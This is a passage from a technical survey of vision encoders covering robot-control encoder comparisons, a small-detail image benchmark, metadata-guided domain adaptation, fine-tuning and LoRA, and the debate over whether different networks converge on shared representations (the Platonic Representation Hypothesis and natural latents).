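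The table gives the average squared error in predicting recorded robot movements, so lower is better. One set of tasks varies where objects are, and the other varies which objects are present.

| Encoder | Small controller, positions | Small controller, objects | Large controller, positions | Large controller, objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP | 0.0706 | 0.0628 | 0.0267 | 0.0215 |
| DINOv2 | 0.0734 | 0.0675 | 0.0256 | 0.0217 |
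| FastViT | 0.0929 | 0.0794 | 0.0283 | 0.0221 |
| RepViT | 0.1557 | 0.1351 | 0.0459 | 0.0357 |

SigLIP was best on both sets with the small controller. With the large one, DINOv2 was slightly better on positions and the top three were nearly tied on objects. RepViT, a small encoder designed for phones, was always last. Testing with only the small controller could therefore have ruled out RepViT, but not reliably identified the best encoder for the large one.

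The reversal is weak evidence. DINOv2's lead over SigLIP on positions was 0.0011, less than the usual variation between training runs, and in one of three runs the two were practically equal. The controllers also differ in much more than size. Neither controller could complete the tasks in simulation, because both had been trained on a different robot arm, so Zeng and She could measure only prediction error. Still, ImageNet accuracy would have been a poor guide. SigLIP had the lowest published accuracy of the four, although the figures come from different kinds of test.

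### Small details in large pictures

Many tests shrink pictures to about 224 pixels on a side before the encoder receives them, which can remove small details. *Clipstral* (Tomasini, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark made from 191 pictures that average 2,246 by 1,583 pixels. Each picture comes with two to four captions that describe the same scene but differ in one small detail, such as whether the statues on a distant bridge are golden or white. The model must match each picture with the correct caption.

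People were right 98.6% of the time, and guessing would be right 36.0% of the time. The 14 models scored between 36.0% and 45.5%, so most did little or no better than guessing. With 191 pictures, a score in this range has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the scores are too imprecise to rank the models.

The researchers then cropped the images to the area around the detail, keeping the original resolution. On these crops, 13 of the 14 models scored between 54.3% and 68.1%, while people scored 99.6%. So most of the models can make some use of a detail when it fills the picture, but they are far from reliable.

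Some of the models also truncate long captions, occasionally before the detail that matters. This may be why one model, which reads only 32 word pieces, scored 36.6% even on the crops. Truncation can't explain the low scores on full pictures in general, because the four models that read whole captions scored only 40.3% to 45.5%.

The way models summarise a picture may be a larger part of the problem. Clipstral, the encoder that the researchers released with the benchmark, divides a picture of this size into about 4,500 pieces. For each of 1,024 features, it keeps only the highest value found in any piece. A statue that covers four pieces therefore affects a feature only if one of those pieces has the highest value for it. The benchmark tests only these whole-image features, so an encoder's dense features might still contain the detail.

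### Images unlike the training photographs

Encoders trained on web photographs get few training images from many scientific fields. Balestriero and LeCun tested the effect of this on Galaxy10, which has 11,000 training images of galaxies in ten classes. They pre-trained small networks on these images with LeJEPA, without labels. The networks then classified galaxies better than DINOv2 and DINOv3, both with a linear probe on the frozen encoder and after fine-tuning.

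A few thousand relevant images can thus be more useful than a huge general collection. The small networks did have an advantage, because they were pre-trained on the same collection that supplied the test and had already adapted to its telescope and image processing. One can also combine the two kinds of training by starting with a general encoder and continuing to train it on unlabelled images from the new field.

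Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Who Needs Labels?*, do this with DINOv3. They also use *metadata*, the records that usually accompany scientific images, such as the place and date of a satellite picture. Their method, FINO, continues training with DINO's losses and SIGReg, and adds a loss for each chosen kind of metadata. If the metadata can take M values and an image has value m, the loss is

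L_meta = −log [ exp(z·pₘ/τ) / (exp(z·p₁/τ) + … + exp(z·p_M/τ)) ]

Here z is the image's features, and pₘ is a running average of the features of images with value m, all scaled to length 1. This is InfoNCE with the average in place of a second view. Lowering the loss makes the value easier to identify from the features. To remove information about the value, the program reverses the sign of the gradient before it reaches the encoder, which then learns features that make the value harder to identify. For continuous values, such as a time, a small network predicts the number, and the loss is its squared error.

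For microscope images of cells, Gardès and colleagues kept information about the antibody, which determines which protein the image shows. For satellite pictures, they kept the region and removed the year. For wildlife photographs, they removed the time of day, and for chest X-rays they kept the direction of the view. They then froze the encoder and trained a small head with labels. The scores below run from 0 to 100 and use a different measure for each field:

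| Method | Cells | Wildlife | Satellite | X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, fine-tuned with labels | 52.6 | 43.4 | 40.5 | 80.7 |
| DINOv3, frozen | 42.2 | 51.4 | 45.0 | 75.9 |
| Further training without labels or metadata | 60.0 | 50.0 | 48.4 | 81.1 |
| FINO | 61.2 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 81.7 |

On cell images and X-rays, most of the improvement over the frozen encoder came from further training on the new images. Metadata made more difference on satellite and wildlife images. The original pre-training still helped. In a lower-resolution test on cell images, FINO scored 54.7 when it started from DINOv3 and 51.4 from random weights.

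FINO trains the encoder without task labels, but the task still influences what the encoder keeps, because Gardès and colleagues chose the metadata using their knowledge of each field and, where necessary, scores on labelled validation images. On satellite pictures, telling the encoder to keep all 13 kinds of metadata lowered the score from 53.3 to 48.4, no better than without metadata. On wildlife and cell images, keeping all the metadata worked about as well as choosing.

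They also tested keeping and removing each of 15 kinds of metadata, one at a time. For most kinds, one of the two choices clearly helped. Some helped either way, and one, the type of cell line, did harm either way because it was closely tied to the antibody. The right choice could also depend on the task. Removing the time of day may help to identify an animal in a photograph, but a biologist studying when animals are active would want to keep it.

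On satellite pictures, metadata guided the encoder better than the task's own labels did. FINO scored 53.3 with metadata, while two methods that used the labels for guidance scored 48.3 and 48.5. On cells, FINO scored 54.7 and the better of the two label methods scored 54.5, a difference well within the variation between runs. With labels, the encoder learns only what separates the classes in the training images, which may not separate them in images taken elsewhere or later.

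### What fine-tuning changes

DINOv3 did worse on wildlife and satellite images when it was fine-tuned with labels than when it was left frozen. Both tests used images from conditions that the training set did not cover. Ananya Kumar and colleagues showed in 2022 how fine-tuning can distort pre-trained features, which makes them work less well on such images.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose an encoder computes a single feature

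z = u·a + v·b

where a is 1 if the picture contains an animal as it looks by day, and b is 1 if it contains the same animal as it looks by night. Pre-training has set u and v to 1, so the animal gives z = 1 at any hour. The head multiplies z by a weight w, and the right output for the animal is 1. All the labelled pictures were taken by day.

If the encoder stays frozen, the head learns w = 1, which also gives the correct output at night. If the head instead starts at w = 0.2 and gradient descent also changes the encoder, the output for a daytime picture, w·u, is too low at first, so training raises both w and u. With small steps, training stops near w = 0.79 and u = 1.26, whose product is 1. No training picture contains the night-time pattern, so v stays at 1, and the output at night is 0.79 instead of 1.

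Fine-tuning has changed the encoder's daytime response to compensate for a badly chosen starting head, and the night-time response no longer matches. Training the head first avoids the problem in this example, because fine-tuning then starts with w = 1 and no error, so the encoder doesn't change. Gardès and colleagues take a similar precaution by training FINO's new heads before they unfreeze most of the encoder.

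The example assumes that the frozen encoder already has the right feature. Fine-tuning improved the scores by 10.4 points on cells and 4.8 points on X-rays, so the frozen encoder evidently lacked some of the features needed for those images.

Between freezing and full fine-tuning, there are methods that change the encoder only slightly. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) leaves a table of weights W fixed and adds a correction made from two narrow tables, A and B:

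W′x = Wx + (α/r) BAx

where r is the width of the narrow tables and α is a fixed scale. If W has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about a million weights. With r = 8, A and B together contain only 16,384.

Mohan and colleagues used LoRA to test how much of an encoder to adapt. For each of six encoders, they tried nine starting layers, adapting everything from the chosen layer onwards, and averaged the results over nine Taskonomy tasks. Adapting only the last few layers worked badly, and adapting the whole network was often not best. The best starting layer was at or close to the one where the orientation score peaked. This was about a quarter of the way through DINOv3 and a tenth of the way through AIMv2. Using the score to choose the starting layer could save a lot of trial and error, but three of the six encoders were different sizes of DINOv3, and training used fewer than 1,000 images.

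How much adapting a model to one task harms its performance on others depends on how different the tasks are. Huang and colleagues' depth encoder became much less useful for other tasks. But when Gardès and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv3 with labels on one collection of cell images, its score for grouping proteins in another collection rose from 46.6 to 53.0. FINO scored 58.8. In the same kind of test on satellite pictures and X-rays, the methods differed by at most a point.

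Such a loss matters most when one set of weights has to serve every task. With LoRA, a developer can store a small correction for each task and keep the original encoder intact. But the encoder has to process the image again for each task, because each correction produces different features.

### Letting the task guide the encoder

An encoder could also receive the task along with the image and use it to select what to keep. People do something similar when they move their eyes. Only the fovea, a small area at the centre of the retina, provides fine detail, so people look at different parts of a scene depending on what they are trying to find out.

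In Katende's example, an encoder needed far fewer numbers once it was clear which region a question was about. Similar savings are possible with images. With patches 16 pixels wide, an average picture in the *Clipstral* benchmark has about 13,900 patches, while a crop of 224 by 224 pixels has 196. Attention in a standard vision transformer compares every patch with every other, so the full picture needs about 5,000 times as many comparisons as the crop.

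On the same benchmark, cropping the image around the relevant detail raised the scores of 13 of the 14 models by at least 15 points. But the crops came from annotations that marked where the detail was. A real system would have to find it without them, perhaps from a small, blurred version of the picture in which the detail is barely visible. If a question asks about golden statues on a bridge, the mention of the bridge would help the system find them, but some questions give no clue about where to look.

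Some existing encoders, such as Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-Embedding, accept a written instruction describing the task along with each picture. Tomasini and colleagues found that instructions written for particular tasks worked better on average than the neutral "Represent the user's input." With task instructions, the 2-billion-weight version was the best at classifying videos among models with up to 4 billion weights. But it averaged 69.5% on classifying pictures, compared with 79.2% for Clipstral, which received no instructions. It scored only 40.3% on the small-details benchmark with full pictures, even with an instruction written for that benchmark.

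These models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the instructions. The test of small details is also harsher than necessary, because it uses one instruction for the whole benchmark, which doesn't identify the detail to look for in each picture. An instruction such as "look at the statues on the bridge" might help more. Still, the results show that accepting instructions doesn't by itself make an encoder good at every task.

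A frozen general encoder processes each picture once and can store the result. An encoder that depends on the question has to wait for each question and then process every picture again, so 20 questions about 10 million photographs would take 200 million runs instead of 10 million. Someone would also have to keep the original pictures, since features computed for one question may be useless for the next.

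This approach still requires designers to decide in advance what might matter. The encoder has to learn from some collection of tasks, and it may respond badly to an instruction unlike any of them. Shen and colleagues' robot controller, for instance, could choose only among Taskonomy's encoders. An encoder that chooses where to look also needs a rough first view of the scene, and its designers have to decide what that view should contain.

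The best arrangement therefore depends on whether the system can look again. A robot searching for a key can move closer, so it can use rough general features to find promising places and then examine them in detail. For a hospital searching millions of old scans, processing them all for every question would be too slow. It could use stored general features to select a few hundred scans and run a task-guided encoder only on those, but it would miss any scan whose stored features contained no sign of what the doctor was looking for.

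## Whether different networks arrive at the same features

In every approach so far, designers have had to decide what an encoder should keep, through their choice of tasks, captions, image edits or training data. It might be possible to discover what to keep instead. If networks with different designs, trained on different data for different purposes, arrive at the same features, those features may reflect how the world is organised more than what any one designer wanted.

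### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their training objective and whether they learn from images or text. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. A photograph of a dog on a beach and a sentence describing it are both shadows of one event. Under the hypothesis, networks that learn well enough from either kind of data end up representing the same events as similar to each other.

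Comparing two encoders number by number makes no sense, because one may output 384 features and the other 768, in no matching order. Huh and colleagues compare neighbours instead. For each item, they find the k items whose features are most similar according to each encoder. If S_A(i) and S_B(i) are the two encoders' lists for item i, the agreement score is

score = average over all items of |S_A(i) ∩ S_B(i)| / k

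Suppose there are four pictures, k is 1, and three encoders pick these nearest neighbours:

| Picture | Encoder A | Encoder B | Encoder C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orange cat | Dog | Dog | Truck |
| White dog | Cat | Cat | Van |
| Orange truck | Van | Van | Cat |
| White van | Truck | Dog | Dog |

A groups the pictures by kind, B mostly by kind, and C by colour. A and B pick the same neighbour for three of the four pictures, so they score 0.75, while A and C score 0. Random picks would score 1/3 on average. The score depends only on which picture is nearest, not on how near it is. If A puts the cat and the dog almost together and B puts them far apart, A and B still agree as long as no other picture is nearer.

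Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision networks, using 1,000 photographs of places and k = 10, and tested each network on the 19 tasks of VTAB. Networks that did well on more tasks resembled each other more than weak networks did. However, 60 of the 78 were ResNets trained contrastively, many of them on artificial images. Part of the trend may therefore arise because networks trained on photographs resemble each other more than networks trained on noise.

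Huh and colleagues then gave 1,024 Wikipedia photographs to vision networks and the matching captions to language models. Language models that were better at predicting text matched the vision networks more closely, including DINOv2, which was trained without text. The highest scores were about 0.16, where chance is 0.01 and full agreement is 1, so on average fewer than two of each item's ten neighbours matched. They leave open whether this counts as strong or poor agreement.

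### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues' main explanation for why different networks arrive at the same features is that fewer solutions work when a network must solve more tasks. In the example with eight images, an encoder with two bits can solve "is it a circle?" by keeping shape and either colour or position. If it must also solve "is it red?", it has to keep shape and colour. Huh and colleagues add that larger networks are more likely to find the best solution, and that networks tend towards simple solutions, which rules out many odd ones.

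Under this explanation, networks would converge on whatever features their training tasks require, so the features would still depend on which tasks are chosen. Huh and colleagues limit their claim to systems trained to do many things well. They also acknowledge that AI researchers often aim for human-like abilities, which could itself make networks alike.

They give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. A contrastive network that learns which observations occur close together in time ends up with features whose similarity is, apart from a constant,

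log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose dogs appear in 10% of scenes, beaches in 10%, and both in 4%. If the two were unrelated, they would appear together in only 1% of scenes. They appear together four times as often as that, so the similarity is log 4, or 1.39. A network trained on text would arrive at the same number if every event had exactly one photograph and one caption, and neither lost any information. Real captions lose a lot of information, so the argument doesn't strictly hold for them. Consistent with this, more detailed captions raised the agreement between language and vision models.

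### What the re-tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways a network's size alone can raise its similarity score with another network. Some measures, such as centred kernel alignment (CKA), compare the similarities between all pairs of items. With a limited number of items, CKA gives a positive score even to unrelated features, and the score rises with the number of features. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. A deeper network has more layers to compare, so its best match improves by chance.

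To correct for both, they shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to the right images, repeat the whole comparison many times, and find the score τ that only 5% of the shuffled comparisons exceed. The calibrated score is

(score − τ) / (1 − τ), or 0 if the score is below τ

Calibration reduces a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.25 to 0.07. Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA score fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration, while the correlation with the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are increasingly similar in which items are neighbours, but not in the distances between them.

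That conclusion is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the CKA trend can disappear because of how the correction treats the best match over layers, so networks may be converging on distances too. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

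In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious problem. Among only 1,024 items, two encoders may agree on a poor neighbour because nothing better is available. When they kept the same photographs and captions but searched for neighbours among 15 million items, the agreement between DINOv2 and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1.

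The larger search is a much harder test, since ten neighbours are about 1% of the small collection and less than a millionth of the large one. When Koepke and colleagues increased the number of neighbours with the size of the collection, agreement stayed about the same. But pairs of image encoders still agreed on even the closest neighbours in the large collection, so agreement is possible on the harder test. Vision and language models seem to share broad categories and differ within them. Given a picture of a car, a vision network may find another car in the same pose, while a language model given the caption may find the same make of car in any pose. Either match could be more useful, depending on the task.

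Agreement can also come from the architecture. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, networks with random weights were more similar to each other than trained ones were. A high similarity score therefore doesn't show that networks have learned the same thing unless untrained networks score lower.

### Dimensions shared by many networks and the brain

In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) compared individual dimensions of trained and untrained networks. They used principal component analysis to split each layer's features into uncorrelated components, more than 200,000 in all. They then predicted each component's values on 872 photographs, using a fitted weighted sum of another network's features. A component's *universality* is the typical correlation between its predicted and actual values across the other networks.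 They calculated each component's similarity to the brain in the same way, using scans of eight people looking at the same photographs.

Chen and Bonner compared 20 copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting weights, 19 architectures trained on ImageNet's labels, and nine ResNet-50s trained with different objectives, including contrastive learning and jigsaw puzzles. In all three groups, most components were specific to one network, and brain activity predicted them poorly. A small minority appeared in nearly every network, and brain activity predicted these far better. When Chen and Bonner reduced each network to its ten most universal components, and then to five, its overall similarity to the visual cortex stayed the same or rose slightly.

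The shared components represent more than edges and colours. In the deep layers of networks trained with different objectives, the 100 most universal components grouped photographs of people, animals, food and sports. In a two-dimensional map of these components, the similarity between photographs correlated with the similarity between their captions at 0.35, compared with zero for the 100 least universal components. Untrained networks also shared components, but these matched the brain much less well, and in deep layers they mostly recorded broad areas of light and dark. Shared architecture therefore can't explain the whole result.

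Shared training images might explain more of it, because the networks within each group had learned from the same images. In a preliminary check on four networks trained on different kinds of photographs, such as faces and places, Chen and Bonner still found shared components that matched the brain best. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports a similar result for recordings from the macaque visual cortex and for people's judgements of which objects are alike.

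Chen and Bonner's analysis does not show that ten numbers are enough for vision. They first reduced each feature to its highest value anywhere in the picture, which removes most information about where things are. Their measure of overall similarity to the brain may also depend mainly on a few large differences between pictures. *Universal scale-free representations in human visual cortex* (2024) found that the cortex spreads visual information over very many dimensions, and that different people share these dimensions too.

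### A theorem about training pairs

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that different networks must arrive at the same features under certain conditions. The proof concerns JEPAs, which learn to predict one input's features from another's, in a simple form where the network only has to give both members of a training pair similar features. If an image network and a text network learn from pairs that relate the same scenes, they arrive at the same features, except that one set may be a rotation or mirror image of the other. Neither difference changes the distances between features, so any two scenes are equally similar in both networks.

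A version with the same four pictures as scenes and one feature h shows how this works. Training minimises

average of (h(z) − h(z′))² over training pairs of scenes z and z′

while keeping the feature's mean at 0 and its variance at 1, which prevents collapse. Suppose half the pairs show the same scene twice and the other half combine the cat with the dog or the truck with the van. The best feature is then +1 for the animals and −1 for the vehicles, with a loss of 0. A feature that records colour would have a loss of 2. An image network and a text network will therefore both learn to separate animals from vehicles, though one may swap the signs.

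If the mixed pairs instead combine the cat with the truck and the dog with the van, both networks will learn colour. Their features will match as closely as before, but they will carry different information. So the theorem shows that networks converge when they learn from the same pairs, but not which pairs to use.

The idealised conditions are that there are finitely many scenes, every photograph or caption completely identifies its scene, training finds the best possible solution with unlimited data, and that solution is unique apart from rotation. Balestriero and LeCun acknowledge that none of their experiments meets all of them exactly.

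Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to the last condition. Balestriero and LeCun describe good training pairs as two observations of one scene. If every pair shows exactly the same scene, rather than two related scenes, then the kind and colour features in the four-scene example both have a loss of 0. One network could learn kind and the other colour, and no rotation would make them agree. The theorem is still correct, but it assumes a unique solution and so doesn't apply to this case. Real networks may still converge because some features are easier to learn than others, but the theorem doesn't cover this effect.

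### Better alignment from better pairs

The experiments give better evidence that pairs matter. Balestriero and LeCun trained text encoders on up to three texts for each of 940 million web images: the image's original text and two descriptions written by an image captioner. One encoder learned to give similar features to different texts about the same image. Others trained on the same texts by predicting the next piece of text, as large language models do, or by matching two corrupted copies of one text. The table shows their agreement with DINOv2 on the 1,024 Wikipedia items.

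| Text model | Number of weights | Agreement with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching texts about one image | 109 million | 0.184 |
| Predicting the next piece of text | 109 million | 0.111 |
| Matching corrupted copies of one text | 109 million | 0.088 |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 0.154 |
| Llama 3 | 70 billion | 0.151 |

The small encoder agreed with DINOv2 more closely than any of the tested language models did, including one 660 times larger. It also reached a similar level of agreement to the next-text predictor with less training, scoring 0.109 after 21.6 million samples, while the predictor scored 0.111 after 900 million, 42 times as many. The researchers didn't score the predictor earlier in its training, so it may have reached this level sooner. Each of the encoder's samples also contained three texts, so the gap in the amount of text was a factor of 14.

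Much of the small encoder's advantage over the large language models depends on the captioner, which had learned from images. In a smaller experiment, Balestriero and LeCun replaced the captioner's descriptions with paraphrases of the original text, and agreement fell from 0.107 to 0.060. The encoder therefore got information about images from the captions, although it was given only text. This doesn't affect the comparison between the three training methods, because all three used the same texts.

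In a test with video, Balestriero and LeCun trained image encoders on either different frames of a clip or crops of a single frame, and text encoders on either different captions of a clip or parts of a single caption. Image and text encoders agreed more when they learned from different frames and different captions (0.067) than when they learned from crops and parts of a caption (0.039). But DINOv2, which learned from crops, agreed more with the image encoder trained on crops than with the one trained on frames (0.144 against 0.132). Agreement with an existing encoder therefore partly measures whether the designers of the two encoders made similar choices.

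### Natural latents

*Universal dimensions of visual representation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes Chen and Bonner's result as among the strongest evidence yet for the natural abstraction hypothesis. The hypothesis is that very different minds tend to settle on the same concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, give conditions that guarantee one observer's concept can be expressed in another's terms.

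Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two distant regions of a gas, and let Λ be a summary, such as the gas's temperature. The summary is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

redundancy: H(Λ | X₁) = 0 and H(Λ | X₂) = 0

Mediation means that once we know the summary, one part gives no further information about the other. Redundancy means that either part alone is enough to work out the summary, since H is the uncertainty that remains. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions, because we can work it out from any sizeable region, and the detailed motions of molecules in distant regions are otherwise unrelated. Wentworth and Lorell's visual example of redundancy is the colour of a bicycle, which we can tell from any of many small patches of a picture. But colour isn't necessarily a natural latent, because the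 patches may also have the lighting in common.

Suppose Alice uses a natural latent, and Bob makes the same predictions about the two parts but uses another summary that meets the mediation condition. Alice's summary can be determined from either part alone, so it is information the parts share. Bob's summary must account for everything the parts share, so it must determine Alice's, though it may contain more. If Bob's summary is also a natural latent, the two summaries determine each other.

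No other kind of summary gives this guarantee. Bob could use all of X₁ as his summary, because once X₁ is known, X₂ doesn't help predict it. For the guarantee to hold in that case, Alice's summary must be computable from X₁ alone. By the same argument, it must also be computable from X₂ alone, and these two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The guarantee also holds approximately, but it can become weak. Suppose Alice's summary is one bit, either value is equally likely, and each part indicates it correctly 90% of the time. Seeing one part leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about her summary. If mediation holds exactly, the theorem limits the uncertainty about Alice's summary, given Bob's, to twice that, or 0.94 bits, which is almost no guarantee. If each part instead consists of three independent indications, the limit falls to about 0.28 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend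 combining small observations into larger ones for this reason.

Many pairs of parts have no natural latent. The theorem also assumes that both observers divide the world into the same parts, much as Balestriero and LeCun's theorem assumes the same training pairs. It doesn't prove that a network will learn a natural latent where one exists. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with limited capacity often will, because a natural latent is the smallest summary that explains what the parts share, but they offer this as an intuition.

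### Whether tasks need what networks share

Networks could agree with each other without capturing the information future tasks will need. Some evidence does link agreement to usefulness. In Huh and colleagues' comparison, vision networks that did well on more tasks were more alike. *Better Language Models Exhibit Higher Visual Alignment* tested usefulness more directly by combining frozen language models with vision networks. The better the language model was at predicting text, the better the combined system recognised kinds of things it had not been trained on.

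But networks can also agree because they have missed the same information. In the eight-image example, two encoders that keep only shape and colour agree perfectly, but neither can locate the object. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that language models' features agreed most on hard problems, where the models' reasoning failed. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity alone can't establish what features represent, and that the hypothesis needs an analysis based on tasks.

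A network that differs from the rest may have the information a task needs. In Englert and Dubbelman's comparison, the masked autoencoder trained on video was far better than DINOv2 at estimating camera rotation. Keeping only the information the two share could lose much of that advantage. Balestriero and LeCun treat the camera's viewpoint as a nuisance for matching images with text, because captions don't determine it, but they note that a system acting through a camera has to track it.

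Chen and Bonner suggest that their universal components support many tasks, since the components appear in networks trained for different tasks. But they measured the reduced networks' similarity to the brain, not their performance on those tasks. A more direct test would be to train heads on the shared components alone, for tasks unlike those used in training, and compare them with heads trained on all the features. The shared components would probably do well at telling animals from food. They might do badly at finding a mole on skin, because a detail confined to one patch isn't part of any natural latent across the patches.
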